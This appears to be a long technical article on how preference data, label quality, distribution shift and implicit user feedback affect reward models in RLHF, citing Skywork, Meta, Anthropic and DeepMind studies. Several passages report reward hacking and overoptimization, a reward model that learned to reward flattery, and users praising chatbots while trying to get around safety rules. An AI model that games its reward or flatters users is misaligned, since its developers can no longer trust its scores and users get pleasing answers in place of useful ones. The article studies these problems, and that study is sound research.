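A developer can't calculate the right budget from any of these formulas without knowing p or the reward model's true error, so measuring the budget directly is more practical. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes HedgeTune, a method that needs replies with both proxy scores and trusted quality scores. Under the paper's assumptions, true quality has at most one peak as N increases, and HedgeTune finds the N at that peak. The trusted scores are expensive, but the developer needs them only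 once, to calibrate N.

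## When do more preference pairs stop helping?

More preference pairs stop helping when their labels repeat the same mistakes. Random mistakes do less harm because they largely cancel out, though they increase the number of pairs a developer needs. In a 2025 experiment at the company Skywork AI, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve a reward model, while adding checked pairs kept improving it.

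### How Skywork filtered 40 million pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or replies written by language models.

The first stage of filtering started from an earlier Skywork dataset of 80,000 pairs and produced about a million. For each pair, a language model noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good reply should do. Human annotators then checked the pair against these notes. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims and a language model to run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves. The team calls these human-checked labels "gold" and the labels from language models "silver".

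The team then went through the same cycle eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. Take the gold pairs it got wrong or was unsure about, and search the unchecked pool for similar pairs.
3. Have several language models label those pairs, with similar gold pairs as examples, and combine their votes.

In step 2, the number of similar pairs the team retrieved depended on p, the probability the reward model gave to the correct choice. If p was 0.5 or less, the team retrieved up to eight pairs. Otherwise it retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four pairs for p = 0.6 and one for p = 0.95.

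The second stage handled the remaining pairs, about 39 million, without human labelling. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the team kept the pair. If not, language models judged the pair, again guided by gold examples. The team also trained a separate reward model on gold labels alone and kept pairs whose labels agreed with that model and with either the best reward model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed this check without any new labelling.

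### What did the filtering add?

The finished reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the previous best open model, which had 70 billion. On votes from Chatbot Arena it reached 77.3%, 13 points above the older model, so WorldPM's flat results on subjective preferences were not a ceiling for reward models in general. (Skywork's training pool probably included other votes from the same site.)

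Liu and colleagues tested how much the filtering mattered on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million pairs with unchecked labels did not improve the reward model over the seed model they had started with. The score kept rising when they added checked pairs, most of all in the second stage, which supplied most of the data. Pooling nearly all the popular public datasets without checking them gave an average score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

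The 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the previous best open model after training on about 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of the early mixture. The rest of the data was still useful. The finished model averages about 86 on the six benchmarks in that test, compared with about 73 for the previous best open model.

The 290,000 figure also leaves out the human work behind the filters. Annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at $0.10 to $0.70 each. The paper includes a sample budget of $50,000 for developers who want to copy the method, but 50,000 gold labels at $0.50 and 500,000 silver ones at $0.05 would use all of it, leaving nothing for the several million second-stage pairs at $0.01 each. The paper's stopping rule is more useful. Under it, developers stop when another million checked pairs adds less than a chosen amount, such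 as 0.3 points.

The better reward model also produced a better chatbot, which didn't happen with the larger data mixture that Ivison and colleagues tested. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks before reinforcement learning. Training with the new reward model raised this to 40.9, while an older Skywork reward model of the same size lowered it to 31.6. The new reward model was trained on both more and better data, so this comparison can't separate the effects of quantity and quality.

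### Who should check the labels?

In a test of a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, and human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added 0.9 points.

Human judgement alone wasn't enough, though. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the score by 0.4 points. Giving them the notes on each pair increased the gain to 1.1, and the full protocol, which added search engines and language models as tools, increased it to 3.2. The three methods used different sets of pairs, and even beforehand, reward models trained on those sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that. Without tools, annotators may have been hardly more useful than language models alone.

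Over all eight rounds, filtering with human guidance brought the score to 79.0, compared with 74.2 without it. This gap may be smaller with current models. Liu and colleagues suspect their language models were too weak to filter well alone. The early rounds used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, though later rounds added stronger ones. An ensemble of all the labelling models scored 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the finished reward model.

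### Why did reversing discarded labels help?

The filters discarded 14 million pairs. The team took pairs from this discarded set, swapped the preferred and rejected replies, and added the swapped pairs to the training set. This raised the average score of the 8-billion-parameter model from 85.8 to 88.6.

Swapping the discarded labels would have achieved nothing if they had been random, so they must have been wrong much more often than right. When people checked a sample, they agreed with the swapped label 92% of the time, so the original was right only about 8% of the time. If the developer knows to reverse them, such labels are as informative as labels that are right 92% of the time.

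Knowing which labels to reverse is the hard part. When the team used older Skywork reward models to choose the pairs, people agreed with the swapped labels only 57% to 61% of the time. In the eight rounds without human guidance, adding swapped pairs raised the final score only from 74.2 to 74.5.

Liu and colleagues caution that they haven't examined the swapped pairs thoroughly and that some may reflect unrepresentative judgements. Most of the benchmarks also have synthetic or automatic labels, so part of the gain could come from agreeing with language models rather than with people. On the team's own human-labelled test, the 8-billion-parameter model trained without swapped pairs agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The team reports no such result for the version trained with swapped pairs.

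### Random mistakes and consistent ones

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* seems to contradict Skywork's experience. It concludes from an experiment that reversing labels at random has little effect on reward models until 30% to 40% of the labels are reversed, a property it calls noise invariance.

Some arithmetic shows why random errors are tolerable. Suppose people prefer reply A with probability p, and a share ε of labels is then reversed at random. The chance that a label favours A becomes

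q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With ε = 0.3, a 90% preference turns into 66%, and a 50% preference stays at 50%. As long as ε is below one half, the better reply is still chosen more often, so a reward model with enough data can still learn the right order, but with less confidence. The same pattern appeared in the experiment, where predicted probabilities moved closer to 50% as the noise increased.

But noisy labels mean the developer needs more data. For close comparisons, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the fraction of labels that are reversed. When 30% are reversed, the developer needs about six times as many labels as when none are.

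The paper also reports the damage in a way that makes it look small. With 30% of labels reversed, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. But guessing is right half the time, so a model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 79% of that would be at about 55%, having lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

More data reinforces consistent mistakes instead of cancelling them out. If a labelling model favours long answers whatever their content, each new batch of its labels trains the reward model further to score long answers highly. Liu and colleagues found strong biases in early labels from their own language models. Language models also labelled much of the public data, so similar biases may be why millions of unchecked pairs helped so little.

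### New prompts or more replies?

Correct labels can also stop helping if the examples are too similar. Hou and colleagues found that new maths problems helped more than extra solutions to old ones. They started with 11,000 questions. In one series of experiments, they used every question and varied the number of solutions to each from 5 to 40. In the other, they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions, starting from an eighth of the set.

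A dataset of 55,000 examples can contain five solutions to each of 11,000 questions or 40 solutions to each of 1,375 questions. Among datasets of equal size, having more questions helped more when the reward model chose from 64 candidate answers than when it chose from four. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost in a straight line as the number of questions grew.

This is probably because a reward model can learn the answer to a familiar question, which doesn't help it with a new one. That applies less to matters of taste, where one prompt can have many good replies that differ in interesting ways. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* found the opposite of the maths result when fine-tuning chatbots on preferences, so the maths result isn't a good basis for deciding how to collect conversational data.

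Even a varied dataset may not have the kind of variety that helps a reward model. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* uses "effective sample size" to mean how much of a dataset contributes to the result. Developers can estimate this by training on larger and larger subsets. On the benchmark RewardBench, a reward model trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, beat one trained on 140,000 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The paper recommends that anyone releasing a preference dataset report how much better a reward model performs when trained on the full set than on a random 10% to 25% of it.

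It also measures information content by how different the two replies in a pair are. The researchers used a separate language model to turn each reply into a vector, and treated pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.8 as highly informative. Training on these pairs instead of a random sample of the same size often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. Larger models can apparently learn from subtler contrasts, so removing similar pairs is unlikely to help much now.

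### Do annotators need to agree?

Developers can have several people label each pair and discard the pairs they disagree on. Nie and colleagues at Meta tested whether this is worth the money. Three annotators labeled each pair of replies, which came from real users' conversations, and the team made three training sets from the labels. The first contained only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed. The second kept all three labels for every pair, including contradictory ones, and the third used one of the three labels, chosen at random.

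The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of reward models that score each reply separately:

| Training labels | Test on one random label per pair | Test on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No training on these pairs | 59.0 | 66.8 |
| Unanimous only | 59.0 | 70.9 |
| All labels, with conflicts | 58.9 | 70.6 |
| One random label per pair | 60.2 | 71.0 |

All three training sets worked about equally well. Training seemed to achieve almost nothing when measured on the noisier test, but the unanimous test showed a gain of about four points. Models that read both replies together gained 5 to 6 points on the unanimous test and about 2 on the noisier one.

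The formula for reversed labels helps explain the difference. If 30% of the test labels are wrong at random, a real improvement of 4 points is measured as only 1.6 points. The unanimous test is also easier because it leaves out the pairs people disagree about, so 71% is not the model's accuracy on ordinary traffic.

In Meta's experiment, keeping three labels per pair instead of one didn't improve the reward model. For training, it is therefore probably better to spend money on new pairs than on repeated labels, though Meta didn't compare the two on equal budgets. Repeated labels are probably more useful in the test set, because a developer who tests on single labels could easily conclude that more data has stopped helping when it hasn't.

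These results fit Skywork's if the disagreements at Meta were mostly random differences in taste, while many labels in the public datasets were consistently wrong. Nie and colleagues note that they studied only how engaging replies were, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

### Getting by with fewer labels

A reward model needs fewer labels if it is given the criteria behind people's choices instead of having to infer them from thousands of examples. In *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a teacher language model with 235 billion parameters wrote these criteria for each training pair. It described the strengths and faults of each reply, quoting the relevant text, then condensed the differences into a few short rules. The team kept the rules only if a language model applying them chose the reply originally labelled as better.

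One 8-billion-parameter model was trained to write rules for comparing responses, and a second model of the same size used them to judge new pairs. In one test, a judge without rules preferred a long company summary that broke off mid-sentence to a short, complete one. The generated rules required a complete answer, and the judge using them picked the short summary.

The rule-writer and the judge both needed very little training data. An untrained judge averaged 85.6 on three benchmarks with a rule-writer trained on 1,000 examples, and 86.0 with one trained on 12,000. Without rules, the same judge averaged 76.4. Training the judge improved its performance up to 3,000 examples, but it then levelled off, even with 20,000.

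This early plateau probably means that the underlying models already had most of the knowledge they needed, and training on the examples taught them to apply it. Much of that knowledge came from the teacher, so "3,000 examples" understates the information used. The 8-billion-parameter system averaged 87.0 after training the judge. Skywork's reward model of the same size averages about 92 on the same benchmarks in its own paper, although the two papers' scores for older models differ by several points. Writing out rules and reasons for every verdict is also much slower than producing one number, which matters for reinforcement learning.

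Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, used no preference labels. They cut mathematical web pages into passages and split each passage in two. They then trained the reward model to score the true continuation of each opening higher than the continuations of the other passages in the batch. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons.

With 11 million tokens of text, this method raised the RewardBench 2 score of a 3-billion-parameter model by up to 7.7 points. The score rose 16.1 points on maths and 5.4 on safety, even though the text wasn't about safety. The gain depended on the wrong continuations being plausible. When the team split passages only at the ends of sentences, which filled the batches with unrelated text, the overall gain was just 0.8 points.

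Reward models trained on web text are still far behind those trained on preferences. The best, with 7 billion parameters, scored 57.0 on RewardBench 2, against 84.1 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning with the 7-billion-parameter model raised a small chatbot's accuracy on competition maths from 26.8% to 42.0%, close to the results with two Skywork models (41.9% and 43.9%). But the same network with a randomly initialized scoring layer, before any training on web text, raised accuracy to 39.9%, so only about 2 of the 15 points gained came from what the reward model learned in that training.

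### Choosing which pairs to label

When labels are expensive, developers want to label the pairs that will teach the reward model most, but researchers disagree about which pairs those are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons between responses with similar scores are the most informative, and Skywork also searched for pairs similar to those that were difficult for its reward model.

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) recommends training an initial reward model, scoring both replies in every pair, and keeping the pairs with a large difference in reward. The researchers reason that a single label can't distinguish a 55% preference from a 95% one. Estimating a near-even split to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 97 labels for that pair.

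Their mathematical argument is weaker than it looks. For a pair with reward difference Δ, the squared error from treating the likely winner as certain is

(1 − p)² × Δ²

where p is the probability that people prefer the better reply. Lin and colleagues average the two factors separately and conclude that a higher p reduces the error. But under the Bradley-Terry model p and Δ rise together. The error is then zero for an evenly matched pair, largest when about 78% of people prefer the better reply, and small again for clear winners. This is a reason to avoid middling pairs, not the closest ones.

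The experiment is more convincing. GPT-4 judged 512 pairs from Anthropic's dataset 12 times each. Its verdicts matched the original labels less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest reward difference, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. Reward models trained on the filtered data also led to better chatbots.

Whether to collect close pairs or clear ones therefore depends on how carefully people will label them. Close pairs are worth collecting if annotators can look things up and spend up to five minutes on each pair, as Skywork's could. If each pair gets only one quick label, clear pairs are safer. Even Skywork's annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide on.

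Meta selected its conversations for variety instead. Nie and colleagues removed near-duplicate prompts, limited any one character to 3% of the data, and reserved at least 10% for the opening turn of a conversation. Neither company reports comparing its selection method with a random sample of the same size, so it isn't clear how many labels either method saves.

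## Does old preference data keep its value as the chatbot changes?

Old preference data stays useful, but it can't replace comparisons of the current chatbot's replies. At Meta, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 correctly ranked 72.5% of the pairs in its own latest batch, but only 56% to 58% of those in the next three. Adding newer comparisons fixed this without lowering its accuracy on the old ones. In simulations, the best strategy was to keep all the old comparisons and collect new ones whenever the chatbot changed.

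### Why reward models go out of date

A reward model learns from replies that past policies wrote but must score replies from a new one, a mismatch called distribution shift. Chai largely avoided it because best-of-4 selection leaves the chatbot unchanged. Reinforcement learning causes it by design, since every update moves the policy further from the replies that people judged.

Collecting more comparisons of old replies doesn't necessarily help a reward model judge new ones. Suppose people like replies best at 100 words, and a very simple reward model can only learn a straight line relating length to quality. If the old policy wrote 20 to 80 words, the line slopes upwards, and a billion more comparisons wouldn't change that. Once the new policy writes 120 to 200 words, the reward model gets every pair wrong, because it scores the longer reply higher.

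Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that no reward model can match human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the replies in the data. Once the chatbot changes, a different approximation is usually best for its new replies, even with unlimited labels.

Their remedy is to reweight the old comparisons instead of collecting new ones. Each pair gets the weight

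weight = [new(A) × new(B)] / [old(A) × old(B)]

where new(A) and old(A) are the probabilities that the new and old policies write reply A. If the new policy is three times as likely to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair counts six times. In tests on summaries and chatbot replies, policies trained this way did better than those from standard methods.

Reweighting gets less effective as the policy moves away, because a few pairs dominate. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pairs carry half the total weight. By the usual formula, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), the dataset is then equivalent to only about 400 equally weighted pairs, and a developer needs new labels.

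People's preferences can also change, which makes old labels wrong. Under distribution shift, by contrast, the labels are still correct but concern replies the chatbot rarely writes any more. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) handles changing preferences with a reward that varies over time, and gives older comparisons less influence.

### Four batches of data at Meta

The best evidence from a live product comes from Nie and colleagues at Meta, who publicly released versions 8 to 15 of their social chatbot between August 2024 and March 2025. Each release went through a seven-day A/B test that measured engagement breadth and depth. Breadth is how often users engaged during the week, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all.

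The team retrained its reward model as new comparisons arrived, each time on all the data so far, and tested every version on every batch. These are the accuracies, in percent, on stored conversations whose final replies annotators compared:

| Reward model's data ends | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
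| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Three more batches raised accuracy on the September pairs by less than two points, but raised it on the December pairs by almost 17.

Results were weaker when annotators chatted with the characters themselves and compared replies at each turn. The September model scored 60.8% on its own batch and 50% to 51% on later ones, which is no better than guessing. The December model scored between 63% and 67% on all four batches.

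The December model did about equally well on all the batches, so the later ones weren't simply harder. People's tastes probably didn't reverse either, because one model could then hardly have fitted both the old and new labels. Nie and colleagues attribute this compatibility to keeping their annotation guidelines nearly constant.

Still, the changing chatbot may not be the whole explanation. If it were, accuracy should keep falling as the gap between the training data and the test batch grows, but it drops by about 15 points at the next batch and then stays level. This may be because the team drew the competing replies from a pool of chatbots and rewriting prompts. If most of the better replies in a batch came from one source, a reward model could score well by recognizing that source, and this would stop working when the pool changed.

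The table also can't show how much the old data helped the reward model judge new replies, because the team didn't report results for a model trained on the newest batch alone.

Developers need to refresh their test data as the chatbot changes. Training on the December comparisons raised the score by one point on the September test pairs and by 12 points on the December test pairs. A team that tested only on the September pairs would have concluded that the new labels were almost worthless.

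### Old prompts go stale too

Nie and colleagues also tested whether the prompts used to train the policy need to be recent. They trained the same starting chatbot twice, once on prompts from the latest version's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the chatbot trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than the one trained on older prompts.

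This is a large effect for a change that needs no new labels. The gain in depth is about the same as that from one of the team's better releases. But the result comes from a single test, and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

A prompt here is a stored conversation up to the user's latest message, so it includes the old chatbot's replies. A policy tends to imitate the style of those earlier turns. The team saw this when it tried to reduce emojis by hiding them from the reward model. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which the team attributes to emojis in the conversation history. Old prompts may similarly cause a new chatbot to pick up the old one's habits. They may also cover topics that users have moved on from.

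### The failure of V12

Fresh data didn't prevent every failure. Before each release, the team measured how often the reward model preferred the new chatbot's replies to the previous version's. It did this with prompts from ordinary users, and with prompts from an internal version that staff and contractors used. The table gives both percentages, followed by the change in engagement in the A/B test:

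| Version | Release | Preferred, user prompts | Preferred, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | 52.2 | 49.7 | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| V9 | September 2024 | 53.6 | 59.4 | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| V10 | September 2024 | 63.7 | 65.8 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| V11 | October 2024 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | November 2024 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | January 2025 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
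| V14 | February 2025 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | March 2025 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.4% | +5.0% |

V12 scored higher on user prompts than any other release, but it was the only one after which engagement depth fell. The 2.9% fall is only just distinguishable from no change, since the margin of error is 2.7 points. Nie and colleagues attribute the fall to overoptimization, saying they had pushed the policy towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

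In the batch results, the reward model trained on data up to 18 November, a week before V12's release, ranked only 61.9% of the December pairs correctly. If a similar model guided V12's training, it was probably much less accurate on the replies V12 was learning to write than on those in its own training data.

Afterwards the team decided that the reward model should prefer a new version no more than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. The paper says that V13 to V15 stayed within this limit, but its appendix gives 68.1% for V14 on user prompts. V14 and V11 exceeded the limit and were among the most successful releases. Elsewhere the paper puts the limit at 70%. The limit is therefore based on one failure, and any cut-off between 68.1% and 70.7% would fit the table better than 65%.

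A large gap between the two percentages looks like a more useful warning. The gap was 27 points for V12 and at most 11 for any other release. This warning is also based on one failure, but the reason for it is clearer. If a chatbot improves on one set of prompts and gets worse on another, it has probably learned something specific to the first set.

The engagement gains don't show how much the fresh preference data helped, because the releases also changed other things. V9, for example, added image generation.

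### Should developers keep the old comparisons?

Developers have collected preference labels in rounds since the early days of RLHF. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers collected labels throughout policy training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Collecting labels during training mattered for summarization but not for simpler tasks such as changing the style of a text, perhaps because a policy can learn those without changing much.

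Meta collected comparisons for *Llama 2* in weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. The team warned that a reward model's accuracy could fall quickly if it wasn't trained on comparisons of the latest chatbot's replies. As the chatbot improved, annotators more often found the two replies nearly equal, which made later comparisons harder to label.

The team also found a reason to keep old training examples. The third version of the chatbot learned only from the second version's best replies, and it got worse at writing rhymes. The team reported that bringing back the best replies from all earlier versions solved the problem, but it gave no figures. The chatbot was trained to imitate these replies, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons, but the risk of forgetting is similar.

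Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the choice directly for reward models. They ran four rounds of labelling and training with a small chatbot, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, with replies from the latest policy. They then trained the reward model on one of three datasets:

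- only the newest round
- all rounds together
- a sample from all rounds, the same size as one round

All three did much better than stopping after the first round, and using all the data worked best. By the fourth round that dataset was four times as large as the others, so much of its advantage probably came from size. The equal-sized sample is a fairer test of whether the data's age matters, and it slightly beat the newest round alone. Replacing some new comparisons with old ones therefore did no harm, at least when some new ones remained.

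The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Restarting each round of policy training from the original chatbot was the most reliable choice, because a policy that had already overoptimized was hard to repair, even with a better reward model.

### Spreading a fixed budget over time

A developer who can afford a fixed number of labels could buy them all at the start or save some for later versions of the chatbot. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contains the best test of these options with human labels. Anthropic's researchers trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of an early chatbot's replies. They trained a second on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the early chatbot, the same kind of chatbot with best-of-N selection,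 and later chatbots trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbot trained with the second reward model.

The Anthropic team's final reward model, trained on all the data, was less accurate on the newer comparisons. It was right on 74% of test pairs from the first source, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Better replies are harder to tell apart, but a reward model has to learn those finer distinctions to keep improving a good chatbot.

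However, this test didn't quite compare equal numbers of labels, because training the later chatbots had already required labels, and the 44,000 doesn't include all of those. The equal-sized sample in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues has the same flaw.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind started with a 9-billion-parameter chatbot and used a larger reward model to simulate human choices. One method collected all its comparisons from the starting chatbot. A second collected them in rounds of 25,600, each from the latest version of the chatbot, and retrained on all the data so far. With the same number of labels, the second method produced a better chatbot. The two methods were otherwise very similar, so this is good evidence that the timing of the labels matters.

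The paper's main result is much larger, but timing explains only part of it. A third method updated both models after every 64 comparisons, and with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched what the first achieved with 200,000. It also wrote 16 replies to each prompt and requested a label for the pair it was most uncertain about. It trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring replies, whereas the first method used random pairs. The paper also estimates that a million labels could be as effective as a billion, but this extends the fitted curves far beyond the data.

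Simulated annotators also have fixed preferences, unlike real users. None of these experiments compared one large purchase of human labels with the same number spread over several releases of a live product, or measured how long a developer can wait between rounds. Meta's batches were four to six weeks apart, and its reward model had lost most of its advantage over guessing by the next batch.

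## Why are retries and continued conversations imperfect labels?

Users write again, press retry and tap hearts for many reasons besides the quality of the last reply. With enough data, the effects of causes unrelated to the reply, such as a phone call that interrupts the conversation, average out, but the effects of causes tied to particular kinds of reply remain. For example, a confusing reply often prompts another message, so a classifier trained on continued conversations can learn to score confusing replies highly, however much data it gets.

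### Continued conversations

Developers take a further message as a sign that the reply held the user's interest. But people also stop because they got what they came for or were interrupted. Chai's daily message limit also cut some users off, and Irvine and colleagues found a spike in conversations of exactly that length. Under the continuation rule, all of these endings count against the last reply.

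They also found that adding one second of delay cut mean conversation length by 3.0%, and adding two seconds cut it by 6.1%. One second of delay therefore shortened conversations about as much as the fitted line predicts for halving the reward model's training data, although the delay had nothing to do with what the chatbot wrote. They give no margin of error for these results, but the margins in their other live tests were about 1 to 3 percentage points, so the two-second result is fairly reliable.

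Users who continue a conversation aren't necessarily satisfied. Someone with a broken program, for example, often has to keep asking for help. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. Conversations in which the developers sounded unhappy lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for happy ones and 4 for neutral ones. This doesn't prove that frustration prolongs conversations, because a long conversation has more chances to include an angry message.

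It is also hard to tell which reply made a user leave. Suppose a chatbot forgets the user's name in its seventh reply, and the user leaves after the tenth. With Chai's cut-off K set to 1, the tenth reply gets a 0 and the seventh counts as engaging. With K = 4, the seventh gets a 0, but so do the three harmless replies after it.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, found this problem in data that included 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. On a test set where guessing would score 50%, a classifier was 67.8% accurate at predicting whether the user would write back. For predicting whether the user would send at least a given number of further messages, which depends less on any single reply, the best accuracy was 58.7%, and they dropped that label.

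Even the more predictable label was a poor guide to quality. Pang and colleagues used the "will the user write back" classifier to choose among 20 candidate replies, then asked crowdworkers to compare its choices with the ordinary chatbot's replies. In 100 comparisons, the classifier's choices won 32 and lost 33. They were also more often controversial, which may be why the classifier predicted that users would answer.

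The label also depends on a time limit. Under Meta's ten-minute rule, a user who comes back after lunch counts as having left.

### Retries

A retry is meant to show that the reply wasn't good enough, but users may also retry out of curiosity or to steer a story. Someone role-playing a marriage proposal might retry because the character said no, even if the refusal was well written.

Chai's own figures suggest that many retries aren't complaints. Users retried about 20% of replies, but gave one or two stars to only 4.7% of those they rated. (The people who rate replies may be easier to please than the people who retry them, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

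The absence of a retry is even weaker evidence. A user who closes the app in disgust doesn't press retry, so the retry rule labels the last reply as engaging. Chai's combined label fixes this case because it also requires the conversation to continue.

A retry button doesn't record the complaints users type. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Users tried again with added feedback or clarification in 26.5% of messages, and repeated a request with nothing new in only 4.8%. If people on other apps behave similarly, a retry button misses most of the times they wanted a better response.

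### Reactions and star ratings

Thumbs, hearts and stars come closest to a real judgement, but users rarely give them. In Google's coding assistant, developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies and they rated 1%, so they answered perhaps one request in five. Most of those ratings were the top score, and only about 47 in 1,000 were one or two stars.

The people who leave ratings aren't a random sample. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a live system whose quality appeared to be 34% based on ratings, but whose true quality was estimated at 83%.

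Suppose a chatbot satisfies users with 80% of its replies. Satisfied users press thumbs-up 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 10% of the time. Out of 10,000 replies, the developer gets 80 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, which looks like 29% satisfaction. A chatbot that satisfied users 29% of the time would produce the same counts if satisfied and dissatisfied users both rated 2.8% of replies, so the developer couldn't distinguish the two chatbots by collecting more ratings.

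The bias could also be in the opposite direction. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, about 76% of the thumbs ratings from October 2024 were positive, as were 73% of those from November. According to the paper, these users chose to give feedback and may differ from everyone else. A developer can't tell whether 76% overstates or understates satisfaction without knowing how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings.

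Users are also selective about when they react. Nie and colleagues at Meta found that people often gave no thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, then gave one to the final answer. A model trained on those reactions preferred long answers to useful questions. Users tended to react at the end of a conversation, when chatbots thank people and wish them good night, so the model learned to reward flattery. It also relied too much on how pleased the user had seemed in earlier turns.

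Even a deliberate vote can depend on how the app displays a reply. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) compared answers that appeared word by word with stored answers that appeared all at once. The stored answers came from the same model and the same prompt, so quality is unlikely to explain why they won only 22% of 474 decisive votes. These voters seem to have preferred watching a reply appear, although Chai's users disliked waiting for one.

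### The wording of the next message

A user's next message can show what was wrong with the last reply, and reading it doesn't require a button. But researchers disagree widely about how often such messages contain feedback, even when they study the same conversations. These are estimates from WildChat:

| Study | Satisfied messages | Dissatisfied messages or repeated requests |
|---|---|---|
| WildFeedback | 1.3% | 4.4% |
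| WildReward | 1% | 17% |
| Jin and colleagues | 1.7% | 43% |

The top row comes from *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which counted all messages in conversations with more than one turn. The other rows leave out opening requests. All three studies used language models to classify the messages and found that praise is rare. The share of negative feedback varies tenfold, mostly because the studies define it differently.

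The figure was higher still when people did the classifying. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. They counted a request for missing information as negative feedback, but *WildReward* treats a relevant follow-up question as a sign of positive engagement. A message like "Can you say more about that?" could therefore be labelled negative in one dataset and positive in the other.

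Automatic classification adds its own errors. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the conversations they had labelled. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Google's team had better results with a simpler task, judging whether a message sounded positive, negative or neutral. Their classifier matched human labels 75% of the time after they stopped it from mistaking pasted error messages for anger. Its sentiment scores correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether developers were still using the tool weeks later.

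Praise can be misleading too. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of conversations from a site where visitors test chatbots, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules, and users praised the chatbot to encourage it to go further.

This method cannot label the last reply in a conversation, because no message follows it. A third of the conversations with Google's assistant had only one user message, so they produced no labels.

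### Which errors average out?

An error averages out if its cause is unrelated to what the reply says. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are bad, and users leave after 12% of the bad replies and 8% of the others. Only about 14% of the endings then follow a bad reply, and 88% of the bad replies count as engaging. These labels look hopeless, but the 4-point difference is real. With about 450 replies of each kind, it would be twice its standard error. (A classifier needs far more, because nobody tells it which replies are bad.)

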